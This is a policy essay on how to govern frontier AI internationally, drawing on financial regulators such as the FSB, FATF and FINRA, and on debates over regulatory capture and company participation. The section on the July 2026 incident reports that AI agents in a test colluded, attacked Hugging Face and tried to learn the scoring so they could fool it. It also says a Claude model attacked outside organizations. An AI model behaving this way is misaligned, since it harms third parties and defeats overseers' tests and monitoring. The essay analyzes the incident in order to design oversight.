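Under the online censorship that Bremmer and Suleyman accepted, governments might label models "dangerous" merely because they dislike them. Decisions about which models to remove can be uneven, as Hugging Face has already shown. It removed models that generated content of President Xi Jinping singing, and a co-founder objected to making models for "political purposes", but similar models of President Joe Biden stayed up (404 Media, *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*). Hugging Face is a private company and was deciding about a joke, whereas an international body could make such a choice binding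 in dozens of countries.

A drafter could limit the power to a short list of abilities, such as help with biological weapons, and exclude speech and political content. The board would have to publish its reasons, except for details that would help an attacker. Its orders would expire unless it renewed them. The Institute for Law & AI's review describes a proposed agency with an arbitration board to hear developers' complaints, and a similar body would be a sensible addition here. Mehta also recommends court review and requiring legislatures to renew the whole system periodically, because a hostile government could inherit powers that a well-meaning one created.

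A short delay before publication would achieve more than removal afterward. Developers of the most capable open-weight models could give a national testing institute 30 days with each model before releasing it. The testers would have to examine it without its safeguards, since the House committees say anyone can strip them out for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The delay would not stop someone from altering a model already in circulation, but it would cover most new dangers because few criminals can train a leading model from scratch. It would need Chinese cooperation, because most Chinese models are open and removing a model from Hugging Face, which is banned in China, would leave copies on Chinese platforms.

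### The July 2026 attack as an exercise

The attack on Hugging Face is a good test of the board because investigators have published a detailed timeline. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in what should have been a closed environment. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to work separately had started to communicate. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored so they could fool the scoring system.

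The table compares the timeline with what a working board could have done. The timeline draws on that investigation and on Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the board could have done |
|---|---|---|
| 8–10 July | The agents made contact and looked for ways to cheat | Nothing, because OpenAI had not noticed |
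| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face reached its peak | Nothing, unless someone had identified the source |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | Ask every large developer to check its own agents |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data | Press for an answer |
| 19–20 July | An internal alert led OpenAI to evidence that its agents were responsible | Have OpenAI stop similar tests and preserve its records, and warn other developers |
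| 21 July | OpenAI accepted responsibility in public | Publish the basic facts |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports | Publish findings based on guaranteed access |

A rule that only the responsible developer must report would have failed, because OpenAI didn't learn of the attack until about a week after it peaked. The rule would also have needed to make the victim, Hugging Face, report the attack without waiting to learn who was behind it. Hugging Face discloses attacks like this, but a bank or an army might prefer to keep quiet.

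The board could have made the biggest difference on 16 July, by asking the 20 or so developers on its list to search their records for unexpected connections to Hugging Face and reply within a day. OpenAI took four more days to find the evidence, and later acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response. If the board had asked, OpenAI might have found the evidence on 17 July. No national regulator could be sure of reaching every plausible suspect, which is the best practical argument for the "single, direct line" to companies that Bremmer and Suleyman wanted.

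Representatives of dozens of governments could not agree on a response in an afternoon, so the board would need a duty committee of perhaps five members with power to issue temporary requests. These requests would lapse after 72 hours unless more members supported them. Because OpenAI is American, the US government would have to enforce any request the company refused, which would give it an effective veto whatever the voting rules.

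The board's most dramatic power, ordering a model taken down, would have been useless in the best-documented AI accident of the year. The prototype that led the attack had never left OpenAI, and OpenAI itself hosted the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol. Useful orders would have required the company to take steps such as pausing its tests, cutting their connections to the internet and keeping records. The board would have needed some of these powers over other companies too, since Anthropic's Claude also attacked outside organizations during testing.

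The attack ended three days before Hugging Face disclosed it, so no emergency response could have prevented it, though better isolation and monitoring might have. Forlini reports that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test, and that the company has since tightened both its isolation and its monitoring. A board modeled on the FSB could agree on minimum standards for such tests, leave national regulators to apply them and then check whether they had done so. This work is slow and very different from censoring the internet, but it is the work the FSB's methods suit best.

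Investigators also needed OpenAI's goodwill. Wijk and colleagues, two from the research group METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at the company. OpenAI chose which dates they could study and could remove unpublished information from their report. They did not examine the earlier incidents during training or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. They stood by their conclusions and said OpenAI had been very forthcoming, but admitted that fear of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders had influenced some of their judgment calls.

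A right of access would remove that worry. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. The board could write this list into a standard that members would adopt as law. The board would also need a well-equipped staff. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 very long transcripts to study and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The researchers also used roughly $400,000 worth of model access, which they received free.

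### Other designs borrowed from finance

Fay and Medhora proposed an FSB for technology before Bremmer and Suleyman did. In *A Global Governance Framework for Digital Technologies* (2021), they asked the G20 to create a Digital Stability Board, which Fay had first suggested in 2019. Both worked at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. They compared the large social media platforms with the banks of the 1990s and 2000s, which grew quickly under light regulation because governments trusted self-interest and reputation to restrain them.

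The board Fay and Medhora proposed would coordinate standards for data, AI and online platforms, check whether countries had adopted them and look for new risks. It would also test new rules on a small scale and pass good ideas to other organizations. Platforms would join its working groups and have their compliance reviewed. Fay and Medhora knew that assessing risks would require access to the companies' data and algorithms, and they expected fierce opposition. They argued that regulators already get comparable access to banks and drug companies.

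This design is closer to the real FSB than Bremmer and Suleyman's is. It relies on standards, reviews and published reports, allows countries to differ and gives no one the power to remove a model. It would therefore be easier to set up, but a full meeting once a year would be of little use during an attack that lasts three days. The board's mandate also covers privacy, fake news, competition and elections, so the board could spend years on disputes about social media before it got to dangerous AI models.

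Another proposal builds on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which blacklists countries over money laundering. Wagman (2026), who chaired a risk group there, sets it out in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*. Governments would first agree on a few norms for dangers that everyone recognizes. Panels of public- and private-sector experts would then judge companies and states by results, because detailed technical rules would be out of date within months. Those that met the criteria would gain trust and access to markets, and the rest would face rising costs.

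Wagman's proposal adds the pressure that the FSB lacks, and rating companies as well as countries could make it especially effective. A large American developer with a bad rating could lose government contracts and foreign customers, even if a bad rating for the United States changed little. The threat would be weaker for a developer that gives its models away, though hosting platforms and chip suppliers could refuse to deal with it.

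A rating is too slow for emergencies, and it would need a coalition large enough to make exclusion expensive. Wagman considers a US–China understanding essential and wants a broader group, such as the G20, to add pressure. Neither government has agreed to accept a rating, so a first coalition would probably have to start with the EU and a few other large economies.

| Design | Financial model | Whom it would oversee | Source of pressure | Main weakness |
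|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geotechnology Stability Board | FSB | Large technology companies and dangerous models | Direct contact and takedown orders | No legal basis for the orders |
| Digital Stability Board | FSB | Countries and online platforms | Reviews and published reports | No emergency role |
| Wagman's proposal | FATF | Companies and states | Access to markets | Needs a large coalition and is slow |
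| Mehta's proposal | Basel bank rules | Developers' internal systems | More testing, audits and isolation for riskier systems | Leaves out companies that refuse to comply |

These designs could work together. Regulators could check whether companies meet Mehta's requirements, and Wagman's ratings would give companies a reason to comply. A board modeled on the FSB could connect the national regulators and run the emergency line.

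The Geotechnology Stability Board need not start as a new organization. Chatham House (2026) compared earlier crises and found that governance created in response to a crisis works best when it builds on existing institutions, expertise and monitoring. It also suggests extending the FSB's crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI, and having the UN's technology office write procedures for incidents that cross borders. Neither step would need a treaty. The FSB's members could hold a joint exercise with AI regulators in 2027, based on the July attack but with a bank in place of Hugging Face, and see which developers respond when contacted.

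## Giving AI companies a seat

*The AI power paradox* proposes letting AI companies join summits and sign agreements on AI, but governments would handle some matters alone and keep a final veto. Companies would not have the same rights and privileges as states, which other countries recognize as acting on behalf of their citizens.

Bremmer and Suleyman did not list the matters reserved for governments or explain who would hold the veto. If every government had a veto, the United States could block any rule that hurt an American developer. If blocking a rule required a majority of governments, a rule could pass over American objections, but the United States might then decline to enforce it.

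### The argument for including companies

Bremmer and Suleyman conceded that technology companies may lack the legitimacy that comes from democracy or a social contract, but they made a practical case for including them. They thought governments neither understood nor controlled AI, so any system that left out "the real agents of AI power" was "doomed to fail". They also argued that in earlier waves of technology, governments gave companies so much freedom that the companies overstepped, and governments then reacted harshly. If developers helped write the rules from the start, they might face less harsh correction later.

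Governments do lack knowledge about AI. Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, wrote that no G7 leader was an expert on AI and that the release of Anthropic's Mythos had shocked them all. But a government can get information from companies without sharing decisions with them. A drug company knows more than anyone else about its new medicine, and regulators make it hand over its trial results without giving it a vote on approval. The EU's AI Act likewise applies to developers that never agreed to it.

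International bodies have a better reason to want companies' signatures. No world legislature exists to compel companies, and a treaty binds only governments, which may need years to pass the necessary laws. A company that signs an agreement can start complying the next day, wherever it operates. That speed matters when open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months.

### What the authors stood to gain

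Suleyman had a personal interest in whether companies got a seat. Inflection AI, which he ran when the essay came out, was small beside Google or Microsoft, and a place at international summits would have raised its standing. The essay discloses his job in a sentence about the July 2023 safety pledges, not where it argues for including companies. In March 2024 he joined Microsoft to run its consumer AI business. The essay had proposed that a global board communicate directly with companies like Microsoft.

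Bremmer's interest is less direct. His firm, Eurasia Group, sells political analysis to companies and investors, who are likely to buy more of it if they come to see technology companies as political powers.

These interests do not all favor the same conclusions. The essay proposed making developers prove that their systems were safe and letting an international board take down their models, and Inflection would have been subject to both rules. An author's interest does not make an argument wrong, but it is a good reason to examine any point where the proposal treats companies more generously than the institution it copies does.

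### Four grades of participation

A drafter can give companies anything from a chance to comment to a vote.

| Grade | What a company may do | What speaks for it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulted | Answer questions and comment on drafts | Officials get technical knowledge and make the decisions themselves | The company chooses what to share |
| Observer | Attend and speak at meetings | It can point out mistakes before a rule is final | It gets early information and regular access to ministers |
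| Signatory | Accept duties in its own name | The duties can apply before national laws do | It can bargain for weaker terms or refuse to sign |
| Voting member | Help decide the rules | It has a strong reason to accept the result | It votes on rules for itself and its competitors |

Bremmer and Suleyman wanted AI companies to sign agreements and help make the rules. The FSB, the essay's model, gives banks a much smaller role. Its members are public authorities, and private firms can attend only by invitation. That model therefore supports consulting AI companies, perhaps with observer status at some meetings, but not making them parties to agreements.

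Bremmer and Suleyman could reply that governments understand banks far better than they understand AI. That was true in 2023 and is still partly true. But governments can hire experts and pass laws, and if they did, they would find it hard to take back a role they had already given to companies.

The International Labour Organization is one precedent for the stronger roles. Each country sends four voting delegates: two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. Workers therefore have as many votes as employers. Bremmer and Suleyman wanted trade unions, ethicists and civil society groups to have "a seat at the table" but named only technology companies as signatories, so their proposal lacked this balance.

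Companies can also sign binding agreements. After the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013, killing more than 1,100 people, clothing brands signed a contract with trade unions on fire and building safety. Unions could take a brand to arbitration, and in 2018 one brand settled a case for $2.3 million, most of it to make factories safer. An AI developer could sign a similar contract covering its own tests and incident reports, while governments wrote the rules for the whole industry.

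An agreement should not depend on companies' signatures to take effect. If 24 governments decide independently and each has a 95 percent chance of accepting a text, the chance that all of them accept it is about 29 percent. If 20 companies with the same odds must also sign, the chance falls to about 10 percent. Each company could also threaten to stay out unless the others weakened the text.

### How companies influence AI policy

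One World Trust warned that including technology companies could give them undue influence and lead to regulatory capture. Bremmer and Suleyman had already written that governments must guard against this danger, but they did not explain how.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to regulatory capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators and a few firms hold most of the resources. Bremmer and Suleyman used nearly the same facts to argue for including companies. The more a government depends on a company's knowledge, the more it gains from the company's help and the less it can tell when that help is self-serving.

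In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues studied how this influence works in the United States. They defined capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. By this definition, neither a bad law that companies had no part in nor a good law they successfully lobbied for is capture.

The researchers listed 15 mechanisms of influence. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with experts from government, research and civil society, and asked which mechanisms mattered most in AI policy. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. The table gives their counts for six mechanisms, with examples of how each might affect an international body.

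| Mechanism | Interviews that raised it | How it might affect an international body |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems officials discuss | 15 | Companies propose the tests that define a "dangerous" model |
| Advocacy: lobbying and private meetings | 13 | Executives meet delegates before a vote |
| Academic capture: influence through research funding | 10 | Members of a scientific panel depend on company grants or computers |
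| Information management: sharing facts selectively | 9 | The board sees a model's successes but not its failures |
| Status: officials' respect for experts and famous executives | 7 | Ministers defer to the head of a leading laboratory |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Governments' positions reflect their donors' wishes |

Some of industry's influence can be measured. In 2023, industry organizations hired 85 percent of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington, and senior European Commission members held 77 percent of their registered meetings on AI with industry.

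Most of the experts feared that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three talked about companies using regulation to affect competition, and one of them thought barriers to entry hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. The essay's main safeguard, a government veto, only partly addresses the fear of weak or missing rules, because governments can use it to reject a bad rule that companies have proposed but not to recover a good rule that companies persuaded them to drop.

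Interviews can show what well-placed people believe, but not how much each mechanism changed a law. Most of the experts did not think industry had already captured American policy on general-purpose AI. They also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they would often have disagreed about whether an outcome was against the public interest.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of regulatory capture in 100 news articles. They listed 27 mechanisms in five categories, ranging from lobbying to hyping a technology and disregarding existing laws. Two researchers read each article and marked the mechanisms they found. Of the articles, 25 came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum, and 75 were Reuters stories published around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France between 2023 and 2025.

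They found 249 instances, and all but 11 articles had at least one. The most common kinds were attempts to shape public debate and ways of getting around the law. They also found arguments used to justify the companies' conduct in 49 articles, most often that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) or that it is red tape (15).

These figures are a poor guide to how common capture is. The forum articles were deliberately chosen to be about capture, so lobbying appeared in 40 percent of them but only 3 percent of the Reuters articles. The mechanisms were also hard to identify. The two readers at first marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 articles and had none in common in 35. They settled their differences by discussion.

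The list is also broader than the usual meaning of capture. A company that broke copyright law would add to the total even if it influenced no rules. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure the extent of capture or its effect on regulation. Their conclusion that policymakers should treat it as an emergency may be right, but it goes beyond their data.

One case they cite is relevant to Bremmer and Suleyman's hope that early participation would make companies more cooperative. Companies helped draft the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and by this account the text became weaker at each stage until protections for human rights were optional. The companies cooperated, but the public got less from the code. The AI Act still kept its fines, which suggests that it is safer to involve companies in drafting guidance than in deciding on penalties.

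*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counters that technology firms have seldom lobbied for rules to shut out competitors. Lawyers, media companies, schools and the healthcare industry might also try to use a central AI regulator to protect themselves from the technology. The trade unions and professional groups that Bremmer and Suleyman wanted to include would therefore need to declare their interests too.

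### Safeguards against capture

One World Trust asked for a detailed plan to keep the new bodies open to useful advice but free from improper influence by companies or governments. Wei and colleagues suggest several parts of such a plan. Governments and civil society groups would build their own technical expertise, researchers would get funding and computing power that did not come from industry, and outsiders would review draft rules. Groups with less money than the companies would have a say before officials settled on a draft.

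Birhane and colleagues draw on efforts to regulate tobacco, drug and oil companies. They cite proposals for binding rules on how officials deal with an industry, and want independent audits and investigative journalism. They admit that such efforts have often failed to restrain large companies.

Disclosure is the cheapest safeguard but probably insufficient. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted it would do enough to curb industry influence, although one cited two strictly enforced American disclosure laws as successes. Publishing what companies tell officials would still be useful, because many companies support regulation much less in private than in public.

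The order in which people work on a rule may matter more. Suppose the Geotechnology Stability Board has to decide how capable a model must be before its developer has to prove it safe. If a committee of developers writes the first draft, everyone else will argue about the threshold the developers chose. The board's staff should instead publish the first draft, with test data that companies have a duty to provide. Companies and other groups would then comment in public, and governments would decide. The board would publish each change and the name of whoever asked for it.

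The board would also need rules about its staff leaving for jobs at AI companies. Several of the experts worried about officials who move to companies they used to regulate, and two mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official. After helping to found the French developer Mistral, he lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements in the EU's AI Act. A waiting period of a year or two would make such moves less useful to companies, but a longer one might discourage engineers from working for the board, which would badly need them.

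### What companies promised in Seoul

Governments had already tried asking companies to sign safety commitments. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, that would define the level at which a severe risk became intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

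By METR's count, 12 of the 20 companies had published a policy by March 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The other eight included Mistral, Zhipu and Suleyman's former company, Inflection AI. Some of the 12 might never have published anything without the Seoul promise. Outsiders could now compare their policies. But 60 percent is a low completion rate for a promise to publish a document, which is far easier than holding back a profitable model.

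The rest of the promises led to disputes. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro and published its safety details only afterward. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its commitments, which Google denied. In 2026 Anthropic gave up its own commitment to pause, which is hard to reconcile with the promise to stop if risks became intolerable.

Nobody had the job of ruling on these cases. The companies set their own thresholds, judged whether they had crossed them and faced no penalty if they had. Voluntary promises can also lead to later laws that favor the companies. Some of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried that companies' safety policies were setting the agenda for regulation. A legislature that starts from those policies may end up requiring only what companies already do.

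Governments also break promises. According to Kirton, G7 members have complied with 74 percent of their summit commitments on AI and quantum computing. His research group at the University of Toronto tracks their compliance, and the Seoul signatories would benefit from similar tracking every year.

### The G7 lunch in Évian

On 17 June 2026, at the G7 summit in Évian, France, the heads of AI companies had a working lunch with heads of government. It was the second formal session with business leaders at a G7 summit, after one with internet executives in 2011. The guests included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Alexandr Wang of Meta and Arthur Mensch of Mistral.

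The hosts treated some of the executives like visiting statesmen. President Trump sat between Altman and Hassabis. Altman held one-to-one meetings with many of the leaders, according to Axios' *New global order* (2026), and Altman, Amodei and Wang each posed with President Emmanuel Macron in the chair where a president or prime minister would normally sit. The Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, described the companies as "quasi-diplomatic players". This treatment may increase their influence, since some of the experts interviewed in 2024 thought politicians liked to be close to famous technology executives.

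The executives did not ask to govern, and Altman told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." According to Newsday's *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026), he called for an international forum to set accepted standards for testing, analyze risks and help countries cooperate. Hassabis wanted a standards body led by the United States, and Amodei urged democracies not to splinter.

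These requests also served the companies' interests. In Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, described common standards as a way for countries to keep access to the most advanced models. A government that wanted those models would have a reason to accept standards that American companies had helped write. The other companies did not immediately respond when Axios asked what the group had discussed.

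The lunch produced no binding commitments, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. The executives attended as observers who could speak but had nothing to sign. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reports that the G7 leaders' joint statement asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how advanced AI might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. This arrangement is closer to how the FSB works than to what Bremmer and Suleyman proposed.

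The guest list also fell short of what the essay called for. China is not a G7 member, and press reports of the lunch name no Chinese developer, trade union or civil society group among the guests. Five of the 11 companies they name are American or have American owners.

Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends taking up the companies' proposal, but requiring that governments and civil society help write the standards and that someone enforce them. The commentary argues that companies would prefer purely technical standards, which would help them sell the same product everywhere and let governments appear to be doing something. It also calls for standards on companies' behavior, such as whether they give smaller developers fair access to models and computing power.

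Enforcement is the more important of the two changes. Brookings points to the blacklist of the Financial Action Task Force and to the Basel III capital rules, which national regulators enforce. Neither precedent requires banks to help decide the rules. Brookings also discloses that Google and Meta are among its donors. Its recommendations hardly favor them, but the disclosure shows how hard it is to find expertise with no financial link to the industry.

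### A standards body run by the companies

In July, Hassabis proposed a US-led standards body that would check advanced models before release and could slow the industry down if necessary, according to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Within a week, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input.

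The administration's plan stalled. By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go ahead without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They hoped to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, but its enforcement powers were still undefined, as Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

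The new body would be modeled on FINRA, but without government oversight it would lack the most important part of that model. FINRA is a private organization, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it and approves its rules. FINRA can fine brokers or bar them from the business, and most firms that sell securities to the public have to join. A voluntary AI body could not compel a developer to join or stop one from leaving when a rule became expensive.

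Membership could also be a problem. Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round of evaluations, and some in the industry fear that the body's standards would become a barrier to competitors. Three large companies would in effect decide which of their rivals' models counted as "frontier" models. They may decide fairly, but a public authority could more easily convince the rivals that the decisions were fair.

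Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, argues that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. That seems right for AI too. Companies could agree within months on a common format for incident reports, which a regulator could later make compulsory. But companies should not make the final decision on whether their own models are safe enough to release.

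### Testing the technopolar claim

Bremmer and Suleyman wanted to give companies a seat because they thought companies had powers that once belonged to states. Five days before the lunch in Évian, the US government had tested that claim when it barred anyone who was not American from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. To comply, Anthropic had to cut off every customer, according to Chan (2026), in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*.

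Anthropic did not think the security concern justified the order, but it obeyed. A company that outranked its own government could have refused. The models came back at the end of the month, after the government allowed it. Altman also accepted the government's authority at the lunch, when he told the leaders that OpenAI was an American company and would be "governed by the laws of the United States".

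Citizens, companies and ministries in other countries lost access to the models without any say in the matter. Macron called the American measure "strictly nationalist" and promised more money for French AI. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said it showed the need to "build out and diversify". Other governments depended on decisions by an American company, which in turn depended on Washington.

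Companies have more power over laws that do not exist yet. The Information also reported that the White House's draft order for a new AI regulator had stalled because Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed it, according to the Chinese journalist 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

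So the government could make a company withdraw two models at once, but it could not settle on a regulator when powerful executives objected. The executives' opposition may not have decided the matter, because the Trump administration had its own doubts about regulation. But the episode fits what experts mainly feared when Wei and colleagues interviewed them in 2024, which was that companies' influence would lead to weak rules or none.

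Bremmer had changed his view by then. In *The Technopolar Paradox*, a 2025 Foreign Affairs article, he worried less that technology companies would displace states and more about what the subtitle calls the "frightening fusion" of tech and state power. His main example was Elon Musk, who owned companies that governments depended on and was then a senior figure in the Trump administration.

The events of 2026 fit this version better than the original, though not perfectly. American executives asked for American-led standards, and OpenAI presented those standards as a route to American models. But the order against Anthropic shows that a government and a company can have sharply different interests even when they want the same country to lead.

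If Bremmer's newer view is right, it weakens the case for making companies signatories. In 2023 he and Suleyman presented companies as a separate group whose power governments had to recognize. But if companies and their home governments often act together, a seat for OpenAI or Google may in practice give Washington a second voice, and a seat for Alibaba may do the same for Beijing. Smaller countries without a leading developer would have only one voice.

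A drafter could limit this effect by consulting companies through an advisory group that caps the number of members from any one country. Under the UN scientific panel's limit of two members per nationality, the group could include two American and two Chinese developers. The remaining places would go to companies from other countries, including hospitals, banks and others that use AI without building it.
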